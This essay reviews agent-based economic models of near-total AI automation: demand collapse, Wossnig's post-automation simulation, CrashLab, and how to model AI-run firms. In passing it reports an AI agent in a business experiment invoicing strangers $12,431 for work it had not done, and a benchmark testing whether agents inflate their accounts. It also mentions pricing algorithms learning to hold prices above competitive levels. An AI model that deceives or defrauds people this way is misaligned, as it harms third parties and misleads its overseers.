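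Borrowing would be a poor way for households to cope with a lasting loss of work. Suppose a household that used to earn €100 a month now gets €40 in benefit and cuts its spending only to €70. Without interest, it owes €360 after a year, or nine months of benefit. It could repay the loan if it found another job, but under near-total automation there may be no such job, so a model that allows this kind of borrowing should also show lenders making losses. Carvalho and Di Guilmi's model has no individual banks or firms that could fail, although debt restrains consumption in the model, which has some of the same effect.

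### Could automation make demand collapse?

The idea that automation could destroy its own market is old. The technology writers Martin Ford and Jaron Lanier have argued that an economy of mass production must shrink if most people lose the income they use to buy its products. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas models this argument and asks how extreme its assumptions must be for it to hold.

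He starts with a parable, suggested by Tom Cunningham, about an island with 100 workers, 10 owners and two products, fish and coconuts. When self-operating nets take over fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is cheap. When machines take over the coconuts as well, the workers have no other work to move to and earn nothing. Each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 units a day, though its machines could produce 10,000.

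The formal version needs two conditions. Workers must spend a larger part of any extra income than owners do, and even rich people must reach a point where cheaper goods no longer tempt them to buy much more. Imas leaves out investment at first, so output equals consumption:

output = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − share of extra income that people spend)

Baseline consumption is the amount that people would buy regardless of their current income. In his example, workers spend 90 per cent of extra income and owners spend 20 per cent. At a labour share of 60 per cent, people spend 62 per cent of extra income on average, and baseline consumption of 38 gives an output of 100. AI then cuts the labour share to 5 per cent and lowers prices by 30 per cent. Lower prices raise baseline consumption only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. The average share of extra income spent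 falls to 23.5 per cent. Output drops to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

The result depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. If baseline consumption doubled to about 76, output would hold steady even at a labour share of 5 per cent. If it only rises to 40, as in the example, output starts to fall once the labour share drops below 57 per cent. That is only slightly below 60, so this version of the argument doesn't need the labour share to collapse. It is extreme because it assumes that nobody invests the money that owners save.

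Imas then adds investment. Normally, when people want to save more, interest rates fall until firms borrow and invest the extra savings. But interest rates can only fall so far, and firms that expect few customers may not invest even when credit is cheap. In this version investment starts at 15 per cent of output. After the fall in the labour share, it would have to exceed 50 per cent to keep output at 100. If investment can't rise that far, weak sales reduce it, lower investment reduces income, and output settles at about 37.

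Imas expects weak demand to slow growth but doubts that it would shrink the economy. People have always found new things to want, from air conditioning to video games, and rich owners might spend heavily on life extension or personalised AI companions. Some work may remain for people for a long time, and governments would probably act before the economy shrank. History strongly supports the claim that people find new wants, but much of that evidence comes from periods when most people's incomes were rising. It is weaker evidence of how much a small group of very rich owners would buy.

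Output can also fall without any shortage of buyers. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models a single firm that faces no competition for customers or workers. The firm has a fixed stock of capital, which it can use with workers or with an automation technology that needs none. Once the technology is productive enough, the firm replaces its whole workforce, its profit rises and total output drops. For example, a firm that makes 100 units and pays 50 of them in wages keeps 50. If it can make 70 without workers, it keeps all 70, but total output is 30 units lower. If the technology continues to improve, output eventually passes its old level. A modeller who sees output fall after automation should therefore check whether goods are going unsold before attributing the fall to weak demand.

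### Who buys the rest?

A simple calculation puts the demand argument and its replies on the same scale. Suppose households consume 85 per cent of wages and 35 per cent of income from capital. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, likewise assumes a high rate for wages and a low one for capital income. Out of 100 units of income:

at a labour share of 60 per cent: 0.85 × 60 + 0.35 × 40 = 65 units consumed

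at a labour share of 5 per cent: 0.85 × 5 + 0.35 × 95 = 37.5 units consumed

Households leave 35 units of output unconsumed before automation and 62.5 afterwards. In a closed economy, the only other buyers are firms that invest and the government. If they still buy only 35 units, output falls until households save no more than 35, which happens at an output of 56. This 44 per cent fall is close to the one in Imas's first example, even though owners here consume a good deal more. A single country could export the surplus, but the world as a whole cannot. AI systems could also be customers if a model let them buy goods on their own account.

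Owners could close the gap and bring total consumption back to 65 by spending 64 per cent of their income instead of 35. That would be a large change in behaviour for people who already have most of what they want, and a modeller would need a reason to assume it.

Redistribution would also work. The government, or a fund that paid dividends to everyone, would have to move 55 units from owners to people who spend 85 per cent of what they get. That is more than half of national income, far beyond an ordinary unemployment benefit. Imas favours a fund of this kind, modelled on Alaska's Permanent Fund, with shares that people cannot sell. Tying the benefit to the average wage, as the K+S model does, would be an odd policy when only 5 per cent of people earn a wage. If the benefit were 40 per cent of the average wage and 95 per cent of people were out of work, benefits would make up 88 per cent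 of household income, and total consumption would depend mainly on the benefit rate the modeller chose.

The remaining possibility is that firms invest the whole 62.5 units. Imas's example uses a capital stock worth three years of output. If 5 per cent of it wears out each year, investing 62.5 per cent of output would make the capital stock grow by about 16 per cent a year. Most of the new machines would stand idle if the economy grew at 3 per cent a year, but all of them would be needed if it grew at 16 per cent or more, many to build further machines and data centres. High saving is therefore most dangerous if AI takes over people's work without making the economy grow much faster. If growth becomes very fast, the economy may have too little saving rather than too few customers.

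Imas describes a model in which too little saving is the problem. In *Robots Are Us*, Seth Benzell and colleagues simulate people who work and save when young and live on their savings when old. Durable software at first raises programmers' pay, but the accumulated code later competes with them and wages fall. Young people then save less, and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent but ends up 4.2 per cent below its starting point, with 65 per cent less capital and 25 per cent lower wages. When people save a much larger share of their income, the same technology leaves them permanently better off.

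Whether savings turn into investment depends on a model's closure, and existing agent-based models use opposite closures. K+S firms invest according to their recent sales, so an increase in saving lowers sales and then investment. In Wossnig's model, output always equals what the economy can produce and investment absorbs whatever households and the government don't buy, so demand cannot collapse. Given the same fall in the labour share, K+S would tend to produce a slump and Wossnig's model an investment boom.

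## Simulations that have tried near-total automation

Wossnig's investment boom comes from the most detailed of five recent simulations of a society in which AI takes over work on a very large scale. That simulation is also the only one in which the automated share of a whole economy gets close to 100 per cent. The other four automate much less, leave out most of the economy, or replace households and firms with political factions, and they are documented in much less detail.

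### Automating 95 per cent of the tasks

Wossnig asked which taxes could raise revenue from AI profits if the AI's owner lived abroad. Wossnig's model has 2,000 households, a government, a foreign sector and a single firm that produces everything. Each run lasts 600 periods. Equipment wears out at 5 per cent per period, so a period is roughly a year.

In the basic version, the automated share rises from 0.50 to about 0.95 along an S-shaped curve fixed in advance, regardless of what the simulated households do. A fuller version has one curve for robots taking over routine work, which rises to about 0.95, and another for AI taking over cognitive work, which starts later, rises twice as fast and reaches about 0.99. Even the AI curve is slow compared with many current forecasts. If it is an ordinary logistic curve, the middle 80 per cent of the rise takes about 44 periods.

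Without its terms for general productivity, the basic production equation is:

output = [(1 − I)^(1/e) × L^((e−1)/e) + I^(1/e) × K^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

Here I is the automated share, L is labour, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and e is the elasticity of substitution, which Wossnig sets at 0.6. At that value human and machine tasks complement each other, so extra machines help less and less while some tasks still need people. With an infinite stock of machines, the second term would vanish and leave

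highest possible output = L × (1 − I)^(−2.5)

Output per worker cannot exceed 5.7 units when machines do half the tasks, about 1,800 when they do 95 per cent, and 100,000 when they do 99 per cent. At 100 per cent there is no ceiling, because output is then proportional to the stock of machines, and the economy can grow for as long as it builds them faster than they wear out. The model has no other source of technical progress, so ending the automation curve at 95 per cent guarantees that growth eventually stops in every run.

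In the equation, L also doesn't fall as I rises, because the model keeps the whole workforce in production. When the automated share rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the people who did half of the tasks all move to the remaining 5 per cent, with ten times as many of them on each task. Human labour is therefore not a very small input, even though nearly all tasks are automated.

With an elasticity below one, automation raises the value of the tasks that only people can do, which helps explain why wages still make up about 40 per cent of income in the mature economy. Labour's share almost disappears in cognitive work, but wages for routine work hold up better. If automation also creates new tasks for people about as fast as it eliminates old ones, the labour share settles at about 60 per cent.

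An elasticity of 0.6 is a reasonable reading of the evidence from economies in which people did most of the work. It is a much less safe assumption for transformative AI, which Growiec and Prettner expect to turn machines from complements into substitutes.

### More capital, much the same inequality

As automation proceeds, the capital stock grows from about 2.9 years of output to between 8 and 10. It settles there because scarce capital earns a high return, and its owners save most of that income, which rebuilds the stock. Wossnig tested this by calculating what happens after a small disturbance. Between 2 and 11 per cent of the resulting gap closes each period, depending on the policy and the level of automation.

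Wealth inequality changes surprisingly little. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every household has the same wealth and 1 when one household owns everything, starts at about 0.6. Without taxes or a government, it ends at about 0.63, and the richest 1 per cent own 24 per cent of the wealth.

Inequality in the model arises mainly because some households earn higher returns on their wealth than others for years. The standard deviation of these returns is five percentage points. When Wossnig reduces it to three, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.44, and when he raises it to seven, the coefficient rises to 0.75. The coefficient changes far less over the baseline run, in which machines go from doing half the tasks to nearly all of them.

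A sensitivity analysis of about 1,150 runs supports the same conclusion. Wossnig varied eight parameters together and calculated a Sobol index for each, which measures the share of the variation in a result that the parameter accounts for, including through its interactions with the others. For the Gini coefficient, the spread of returns has an index of 0.61 and their persistence 0.24. The indices for tax avoidance and for moving wealth abroad are only 0.05 to 0.06, although a repeat of the analysis put them nearer 0.13. For the government's net worth, the elasticity of substitution has an index of about 1.0 and the other parameters are close to zero. The analysis assumes a wealth tax throughout. Under that policy, the simulated government's net worth depends almost entirely on a parameter that transformative AI may well change.

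The taxes have large effects. A 2 per cent annual wealth tax lowers the Gini coefficient to about 0.15, whereas an income tax that funds a universal basic income leaves it at 0.58. The wealth tax works partly by moving shares to the state at book value, which assumes that the state could take over a large part of the economy without share prices falling, so its real effect would probably be smaller.

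All these distributional results depend on the 2,000 households, but the path of output hardly does. For the stability test, Wossnig reduces the real economy to one equation that links this period's capital stock to the next period's. The agent-based part of the model therefore shows who owns an automated economy, but not how an economy becomes automated.

### A foreign owner with nothing else to buy

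In the fuller version, the firm pays to use AI. It needs computing equipment, which is ordinary capital, and also pays AI's owner a licence fee. Wossnig sets the fee at a quarter of the value that cognitive work produces. Cognitive work accounts for about half of output, so the fee comes to about 13 per cent of output in every period. Economists call income above the cost of supplying something a rent.

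The country in the main scenario resembles the United Kingdom, and the owner lives in the United States or China. The firm deducts the licence fee from its taxable profit, so it pays almost no corporation tax. The owner uses the money to buy shares in the domestic economy and ends up with about 69 per cent of its capital. A 15 per cent tax on income from robots reduces the owner's share only to 64 per cent, because the rent comes from AI. A 10 per cent levy on the value that AI produces reduces it to 51 per cent. A 30 per cent tax on the licence fee, with the proceeds going to residents, reduces it to 40 per cent.

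If the owner lives in the country instead, ownership doesn't drift abroad, but the Gini coefficient is 0.60 rather than 0.54. The domestic figure excludes a foreign owner's wealth, so a country can look more equal because the richest owner of its assets lives abroad.

The 69 per cent partly reflects what the owner is allowed to buy. The main scenario has no trade in goods, so the owner can spend the licence fee only on British assets, not on goods such as cars or whisky. When Wossnig lets the owner take the entire fee home as goods, foreign ownership falls to zero. Domestic output also falls, to about 70 to 75 per cent of what it would otherwise be, because less of the income is invested in Britain. The best available evidence, from other kinds of foreign investment, suggests that owners take home about half of what they earn.

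The size of the fee is also uncertain. If AI's owner gains pricing power as automation proceeds, the fee doubles to about a quarter of output and foreign ownership reaches 82 per cent. The foreign stake disappears if competition between AI providers eliminates the fee. AI companies were still making losses when Wossnig wrote, so assuming a lasting rent means forecasting how the market will develop.

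Because the model has only one firm, it can represent AI as something a company buys but not as something that runs a company and takes customers from its competitors. Wossnig considers adding more firms the most important remaining structural extension.

### What the closure decides

In this model output always stays at potential, and investment absorbs whatever consumers and the government don't buy. If displaced workers spend 10 units less, the firm installs 10 more units of machines, even without a sales forecast or any prospect of profit. In the mature economy the yield on domestic shares is slightly negative, according to Wossnig, but savings continue to flow into new capital. Real firms would probably stop expanding at that yield. Their orders would fall, and the demand problem described in the previous section would begin. The investment rule excludes that possibility, so the absence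 of a slump in the model isn't evidence that automation wouldn't cause one.

Because the closure keeps the whole workforce in production, Wossnig has to add unemployment afterwards. The program takes the labour displaced by automation, subtracts the new human tasks, and counts a fraction of the remainder as unemployed, starting with the least skilled. If displacement net of new tasks is 40 per cent of labour and the fraction is 0.3, unemployment is 12 per cent. The total wage bill doesn't change. Those who still have jobs share it, and the state pays the unemployed a benefit.

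Unemployment settles between 10 and 20 per cent, after a higher temporary peak, if the fraction is moderate and enough new tasks appear to balance the losses. It approaches half of the workforce if the fraction is high and no new tasks appear. Production is the same in both cases. The simulation gives little independent support to the warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of unemployment between 10 and 20 per cent, because moving the fraction from 0.1 to 0.5 changes unemployment by more than 20 percentage points. Wossnig describes the fraction as the parameter with the weakest basis in evidence.

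Nothing in the model limits public debt either. In one scenario the state pays a universal income out of a 15 per cent income tax, and its net debt reaches about 420 times output per head. Lenders never refuse, and the interest rate stays at 2 per cent. This run shows that the policy can't last, but not when or how it would fail.

Wossnig discusses most of these weaknesses openly. The main items on the paper's own list of limits are these:

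- The lasting AI rent is an assumption, and nobody can easily measure it.
- The pace and extent of automation are inputs, so the largest real-world uncertainty isn't among the results.
- The effect of automation on wages depends on an elasticity that economists dispute.
- Weak demand can't cause a recession, and there is no inflation, monetary policy, banking or credit cycle.
- There is one good and one firm, with no regions or separate industries, so the model can't show which workers or places lose most.
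- Households and firms follow fixed rules and form no expectations. Nobody invests early because they expect AI to succeed.
- The inequality results depend on the assumed spread of returns.
- AI's owner can't lobby, and a foreign government can't retaliate against a tax.
- The model has no measure of welfare and largely ignores the benefit to consumers of cheaper goods.
- The parameters come from the economy before AI transformed it.

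The paper describes the last item as the deepest problem. The model also has no energy sector, so it can't assess a proposed tax on data centres' electricity.

Wossnig advises readers to trust the ranking of the taxes and the direction in which ownership moves, but to treat every magnitude as illustrative. This seems right for the taxes, whose ranking stayed the same when the fee varied from 10 to 40 per cent of cognitive production. The ownership result is less impressive because it holds for a foreign owner who reinvests an untaxed rent in the country, and whose holdings naturally grow with each purchase of shares.

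### CrashLab and the slump

CrashLab, a simulator from the think tank New Consensus, is built around the opposite closure. New Consensus' *What happens when AI can do most jobs better than humans?* describes the full version, which has one million households, 50,000 firms, three banks and a government. Layoffs and weak sales reinforce each other, as they do in the K+S model.

The equations in New Consensus' *Methodology* show how this can happen. A firm decides how many people to employ from the sales it expects:

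target workforce = expected sales × (1 + reserve) ÷ output per worker

If expected sales drop by 10 per cent, the target drops by 10 per cent too. A firm can cut its workforce by up to 25 per cent in a month but increase it by only 15 per cent, so jobs can disappear faster than they return. Firms borrow to invest only if they are profitable and short of capacity. A CrashLab firm therefore has no reason to install machines when consumption is weak, unlike Wossnig's firm, which would install more.

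These equations do not include AI itself. Output is the smaller of what the workers can produce and what the machines allow, as with the fixed crews in Fierro's model, so adding machines never replaces workers. Productivity rises by 0.05 per cent a month until it reaches ten times its starting level, which would take more than 380 years. At that limit, a unit of output would still need a tenth of the original labour.

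The automation comes from a separate scenario, New Consensus' *Three Futures*, which assumes that AI permanently replaces 25 per cent of all workers over five years, starting with 2 per cent in the first year and ending with 8 per cent in the fifth. By the tenth year, unemployment is 40 to 50 per cent and GDP has halved. The page labels its figures as placeholders until the full simulation can produce results. They are the modellers' expectations and should not be cited in a debate as simulation results.

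New Consensus' *Simulate the Crash Before It Happens* goes further and claims that no settings avoid a crash without social intervention. No number of runs could establish that for every possible setting. The claim is also hard to assess because the published rules seem to belong to different versions of the program. For example, new firms enter only when fewer than 150 are active, so in an economy of 50,000 firms, 99.7 per cent would have to fail before any were replaced. The threshold probably dates from a smaller version, but if it still applies, the full simulation could run out of firms even without AI.

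The documented model also includes substantial intervention. The unemployed receive 40 per cent of the average wage, and once unemployment passes 10 per cent, the government starts hiring people, up to 30 per cent of the workforce. A useful test would be to run the model with these rules on and off and publish the unemployment rate each time.

### Firms that choose to automate

Neither of these models explains why firms automate, which is the main subject of *Simulating the End of Work and Money*. Its simulated firms repeatedly adjust how much they automate, in a game that resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off if all of them make it.

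In a made-up example, two firms each earn €10 million in profit. Automation costs €3 million, and a firm that automates alone takes €5 million of profit from its competitor. It then earns €12 million and the competitor earns €5 million. If both automate, neither gains customers and each earns €7 million. Each firm earns more by automating whatever the other does, so both automate and end up poorer. If automation costs €6 million instead, neither firm gains by automating.

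In the published results, strong competition leads to nearly complete automation in some sectors, while high costs leave others only partly automated. The simulated firms bring about this automation themselves. But the abstract reports no figures, number of firms or equations, so readers cannot tell from it how close "near-complete" comes to 100 per cent. It also presents competition in isolation from technological and macroeconomic causes. The simulation is therefore a possible account of how an economy reaches near-total automation, but it explains little about who would buy the goods afterwards.

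Competition is one of several influences on firms in complexity-econ's *SFC-ABM Core Engine*, a program from a Polish research project. It simulates 10,000 firms in six sectors over 120 months, using figures from Polish official statistics. A firm can stay traditional, become a hybrid that combines AI with a smaller workforce, automate fully, or go bankrupt. Its decision depends on expected profit, digital readiness and what other firms do. Adoption among its neighbours in a network and a measure of panic across the economy each have a weight of 40 per cent.

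AI doesn't improve during a standard run. Instead, a universal basic income of, for instance, 2,000 złoty a month starts in month 30 and triggers automation. The project has produced seven papers, beginning with *The Acceleration Paradox*. *Complexity Economics*, complexity-econ's summary of their findings, reports that a moderate basic income causes automation rather than just responding to it. The effect begins at around 500 złoty and reverses when the payment is higher still. The summary doesn't explain why, but perhaps people with a basic income hold out for higher wages, which makes AI comparatively cheap.

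With a payment of 500 złoty, the economy-wide totals look good. But when complexity-econ replaced the single household sector with 100,000 separate households, the same payment coincided with the worst hardship, with 45 per cent of households in poverty and 17.3 per cent bankrupt. This is a strong argument for simulating individual households, whatever the merits of the rest of the model.

Another finding is that the elasticity of substitution hardly matters. Changing it by a factor of five to nine moved adoption by only 1.5 percentage points. The elasticity enters a firm's decision through a profitability threshold:

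threshold = 0.88 + 0.075 × log₁₀(elasticity), up to a maximum of 1

Because of the logarithm, even a ninefold change in the elasticity moves the threshold by only 0.07, so the small effect may come more from the formula than from anything about firms. complexity-econ sets the elasticity at 10 for manufacturing and 50 for outsourced business services, with no sector below 1, while Wossnig uses 0.6 for both robots and AI. Machines are therefore easy replacements for workers in complexity-econ but complements to them in Wossnig's model, although both cite data in support.

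Adoption also stays far from total. It rises from about 12 to about 43 per cent when the model includes supply chains between sectors, but falls back when these links become very strong and bad loans accumulate. The 43 per cent probably includes both hybrid and fully automated firms, since the program counts them together as well as separately. Hybrids keep 50 to 90 per cent of their workers, depending on the sector. If every firm became a hybrid, about 71 per cent of jobs would remain.

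### Political factions instead of households

All the models described so far leave politics out or reduce it to tax rates and benefits. *Will AI kill capitalism?*, by the British journalist Paul Mason (2026), makes politics central. It simulates a wargame about the United Kingdom with five players: the state, established domestic companies, workers, American AI companies and China. Over six electoral cycles up to 2060, the players choose tactics ranging from coexistence to a mass strike against AI or a ban on corporate ownership of it. They remember what others did to them and which of their own tactics failed.

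If support for centrist democratic government falls below 40 per cent, the state must ally with either domestic companies or the American ones to avoid fiscal collapse. Mason ran the game with human players and then tens of thousands of times by computer. In almost all runs in which the state stayed democratic, it sided with domestic business and workers and accepted less productive AI. In many of them, Britain moved beyond capitalism. No starting values produced stable capitalism by 2060.

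These results are hard to assess because the magazine column reporting them gives no equations or parameter values and doesn't define "stable". Repeated runs only show how the game turns out under its own rules, and those rules may be why capitalism never survives. Mason had already predicted, in 2015, a gradual move to a post-capitalist economy, so it would be particularly useful to know how much the rules favour that outcome.

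At least one of the game's assumptions affects the outcome and is open to question. Mason reasons that when wages collapse, only corporation tax is left to fund the state. In Wossnig's model of the same country, corporation tax collects almost nothing from foreign-owned AI, so an alliance with the American companies might not rescue the budget unless it included a different tax. But Mason's players can go on strike or ban corporate ownership of AI, and Wossnig's model allows neither.

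### The five simulations compared

| Simulation | What drives automation | Main simplifications | Result | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wossnig | A curve fixed in advance, up to 95 per cent of tasks, or 99 per cent in cognitive work | One firm; output always at potential; investment absorbs all saving | Capital worth 8–10 years of output; about 70 per cent foreign ownership if the licence fee is untaxed and stays a constant share of output, more if it rises; 10–20 per cent unemployment in the balanced case | Equations, parameters and limits in detail |
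| CrashLab (New Consensus) | An assumed loss of 25 per cent of jobs over five years | No AI in the production equations; no foreign trade | Placeholder figures only: 40–50 per cent unemployment and half of GDP lost | Equations published, but with inconsistent rules and no results for the AI scenario |
| *Simulating the End of Work and Money* | Competition between firms | Competition isolated from technological and macroeconomic causes | Nearly complete automation in some sectors, partial in others | Abstract without figures |
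| SFC-ABM Core (complexity-econ) | Firms' choices after a basic income begins | AI doesn't improve in standard runs; one household sector in the core version | Adoption of about 12 per cent, or 43 per cent with supply chains | Program description and brief summaries of the papers |
| Mason | Unclear; a struggle over AI's gains shapes the outcome | Five factions in place of households and firms | No stable capitalism by 2060 | Magazine column without equations or parameter values |

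## AI systems as firms

A firm in the K+S model forecasts demand from its recent sales, hires workers, sets a mark-up, borrows if it has to, and gains or loses market share. When it fails, one new firm, usually smaller, replaces it. Some of these rules would still work if an AI system ran the firm, but the rules for growth and entry would not.

### Tool, staff or manager

A firm can use AI as a tool, as a replacement for its staff or as its manager, and each role requires a different change to the agent-based model.

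| Role of AI | Example | What changes in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool in a human firm | An accountant closes the books in half the time | Output per worker rises; the decision rules stay |
| Replacement for staff | A translation agency has an owner but no translators | Compute and licence fees replace most wages; growth no longer requires hiring |
| Manager | Software sets prices, orders stock and hires baristas | The rules for forecasting, pricing, borrowing and investing; wages may stay |

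These roles can occur separately. Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) point out in *The Agentic Economy* that a firm can use AI tools without delegating any economic decisions. A firm can also have an AI manager and an entirely human staff.

A model with one representative firm cannot distinguish an economy where every firm uses the same tool and needs five workers per 1,000 units of output from one where half of the output comes from firms that need ten workers and half from firms that need none. The single simulated firm would need five workers in either case. But if the firms without staff charge less, and their sales grow by 10 per cent per period relative to everyone else's, they will have 90 per cent of the market after 23 periods. The economy will then need only one worker per 1,000 units, even though no firm has invented or adopted anything. An AI manager is even harder to detect in such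 a model, because the production equation may not change at all.

Wossnig represents the shift from AI that assists human firms to AI that does whole jobs as a rise in the licence fee, which reaches almost half of output in the extreme case. This captures who receives the income but not which firms outcompete others, and Wossnig would like to add competing firms.

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, do give assisting and independent AI separate equations. They build their simulation in five steps:

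1. People produce everything, using a fixed stock of resources.
2. AI systems take some of the resources and make people more productive.
3. The second version gains a network bonus, which grows with the square of the number of AI systems per person.
4. AI systems produce on their own, and their output is added to people's.
5. The fourth version gains the network bonus.

The parameters come mostly from Chinese data. The model has 770 million workers. It starts with 149.5 million AI systems and adds 5 million a year for 20 years. AI's ability to use resources improves by up to 20 per cent, along an S-shaped curve.

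In the second version, output in year 20 is 23.4 per cent higher than without AI. However, the published equations already give a gain of nearly 22 per cent at the start, so two decades of progress add less than two percentage points. Output is highest when people use 76 per cent of the resources and AI uses 24 per cent, but moving to that split from the standard 85 and 15 raises output by less than 1 per cent. The network bonus adds only 0.15 per cent in the first year and 0.40 per cent in the twentieth, which does little to support Qian and Liu's description of network effects as key accelerators.

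Independent AI producers raise output much more, but this result depends on how Qian and Liu estimated AI's efficiency. They calculated people's efficiency from 2010 data and attributed to AI all the 2019 output that this efficiency couldn't explain. By this method, AI produced about 40 per cent of China's GDP three years before ChatGPT was released. The simulation also treats all members of a group as identical, so no firm can outcompete another.

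### How AI systems manage businesses now

How far a modeller should change the decision rules depends on how AI systems manage firms. Several groups tested this with real money in 2026. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses and chose what to sell. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000 and that together they made 12 sales worth $825.91. All 15 lost money, even before the cost of compute. GPT-6.2 Astra lost an average of $89 per business, Claude $203 and Gemini $256. Claude made 11 of the sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first because it spent little. Few human founders would make a profit in 77 hours either, so the losses are weak evidence about how AI systems would perform over longer periods.

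Compute can be expensive. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven AI systems each received $300 and a computer for 72 hours. They earned nothing and together lost nearly $3,200. Running the models accounted for about $2,800 of that, or $400 per business. At that rate, running one business's model for a year would cost about $49,000, similar to a wage. An established product didn't help much. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an AI system ran an existing app for 24 hours, increased its users from 61 to 66 and lost $447.

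Andon Labs has also put AI systems in charge of human staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore 2026) reports that a Stockholm café managed by Gemini took in $5,700 in its first weeks and spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, partly on setup. Gemini arranged electricity, permits and job advertisements. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, probably because earlier orders had dropped out of its working memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan 2026) reports that an AI shop manager in San Francisco dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first needed a reminder of its own staff policy.

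AI systems do better in some simulated businesses. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, they start with $500 and run a vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score has been rising by about $822 a month. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, the best open-weight model learned to bargain suppliers down over repeated orders and earned ¥416,252 in a simulated year of online trading, 38 per cent more than GLM 5.2.

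AI systems do worse in harder tests. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) put eleven language models in charge of a simulated company's resources, and only 16 per cent of the runs survived all 132 months. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five AI systems manage 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, and four of them did worse than a simple rule-based program for controlling stock. For now, a rule of thumb may therefore describe an AI manager better than an assumption of perfect planning. Because AI systems are improving quickly, modellers should let management quality vary rather than fix it at the 2026 level.

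### Forecasts, prices and credit

The forecasting rule would be the easiest to adapt. *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model* analyses a variant in which firms choose among five forecasting rules and tend to switch to those that have recently worked well. Suppose sales rose from 100 to 110. A naive firm expects 110 again. A weak trend-follower adds 0.4 times the latest increase and expects 114, while a strong one adds 1.3 times and expects 123. Modellers could represent an AI forecaster as a sixth rule that uses more information. This might not change the simulated economy much, because several forecasting parameters had far weaker effects than the credit and structural settings.

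Pricing needs a bigger change, because the mark-up would have to apply to compute, energy and machines instead of wages. The size of the mark-up could also change. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They also cite evidence from German petrol stations, which began using such algorithms in 2017. One explanation is that the algorithms experiment too little to find that a lower price would be more profitable. But Andon Labs observed price wars in a competitive version of Vending-Bench, where AI systems run vending machines at the same location. A simulated AI manager should therefore respond directly to competitors' prices, which could raise or lower mark-ups.

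Lending rules assume honest accounts, because simulated firms never lie about their net worth or sales. In the Bottleneck Labs experiment, one AI system sent strangers invoices for $12,431 for work it hadn't done. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tests for this kind of behaviour. Six AI systems run the farmers, roasters and retailers in a simulated coffee trade for 90 days, and the researchers check whether pressure to meet targets leads the systems to inflate their figures. A credit rule for AI-run firms would need to include the chance that accounts are false and the cost of checking them.

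### Copying a successful firm

Existing models already copy firms, but only to replace bankrupt ones. *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) replaces each bankrupt firm with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, giving the copy no debt and one employee. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (2013) restarts bankrupt firms with the average parameters of healthy ones. Both rules keep the number of firms constant.

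Other models let the number of firms vary. New firms with one to three workers enter at a constant rate in *Heterogeneous Enterprises in a Macroeconomic Agent-Based Model* (2012), and fewer firms enter when interest rates are high in *A new approach to business fluctuations*. But none of these rules allows a profitable firm to copy itself.

If a firm's managers and staff are software, a copy of the firm may cost little more than the compute to run it. Entry should then depend on whether another copy would pay for itself. For example, a market that yields €1 million a year in profit before overheads, shared equally among the firms in it, can support ten firms if overheads are €100,000 per firm, or a thousand if they are €1,000.

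The same low cost could instead produce one enormous firm. Hadfield and Koh argue that the usual limits on a firm's size come from people, who communicate slowly and need supervision because most of them dislike work. AI systems can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can try to build them not to shirk. A large firm also collects more data from its production, which it can use to improve every copy of its software. This could keep lowering the firm's costs per unit as it grows.

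Firms could also spread across industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialists into one with a few large firms active in many markets. They add that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power or harm consumers. The basic K+S model cannot produce this change, because each firm belongs permanently to one of two industries. A modeller would have to let firms diversify, merge and split. Whether cheap copying then produces many firms or only a few would depend mainly on who can use the successful software, so the model should also include access to it.

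A firm staffed by AI could expand without waiting to hire. CrashLab limits hiring so that a firm needs at least five months to double its workforce. A software company staffed by AI could double in size as soon as it had the customers and the compute. A manufacturer would still have to wait for machines, and if many firms expanded at once, compute would become more expensive for all of them.

Customers also limit how fast a firm can gain market share. If a firm's sales grow by 10 per cent per period relative to everyone else's, it takes about 48 periods to go from 1 per cent of the market to half. The gradual K+S rule for market share could remain reasonable as long as people do the shopping, however fast the firms are.

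With a badly written copying rule, copies could also take over the simulation. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines. If the market can't distinguish ordinary machines from those that multiply too fast, the fast-multiplying ones spread until human consumption falls to zero. The result is extreme, but it is a good reason to make each copy pay for its compute and find customers.

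### Faster than the time step

A K+S firm sets its price once per period. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI systems to make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise as they happen. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of markets in which AI systems trade with each other. They classify these economies by whether they emerge by themselves or are designed, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. They think that present trends lead to a large, unplanned and highly permeable sandbox economy.

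Tomašev and colleagues mainly warn of a crash like the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, according to Hadfield and Koh. If AI systems traded ordinary goods and services this way, a similar crash could spread through a permeable boundary to human firms and households. They suggest separate currencies for AI markets as one way to limit the damage. They also expect constant high-speed negotiation, in which users with more capable AI systems get better deals.

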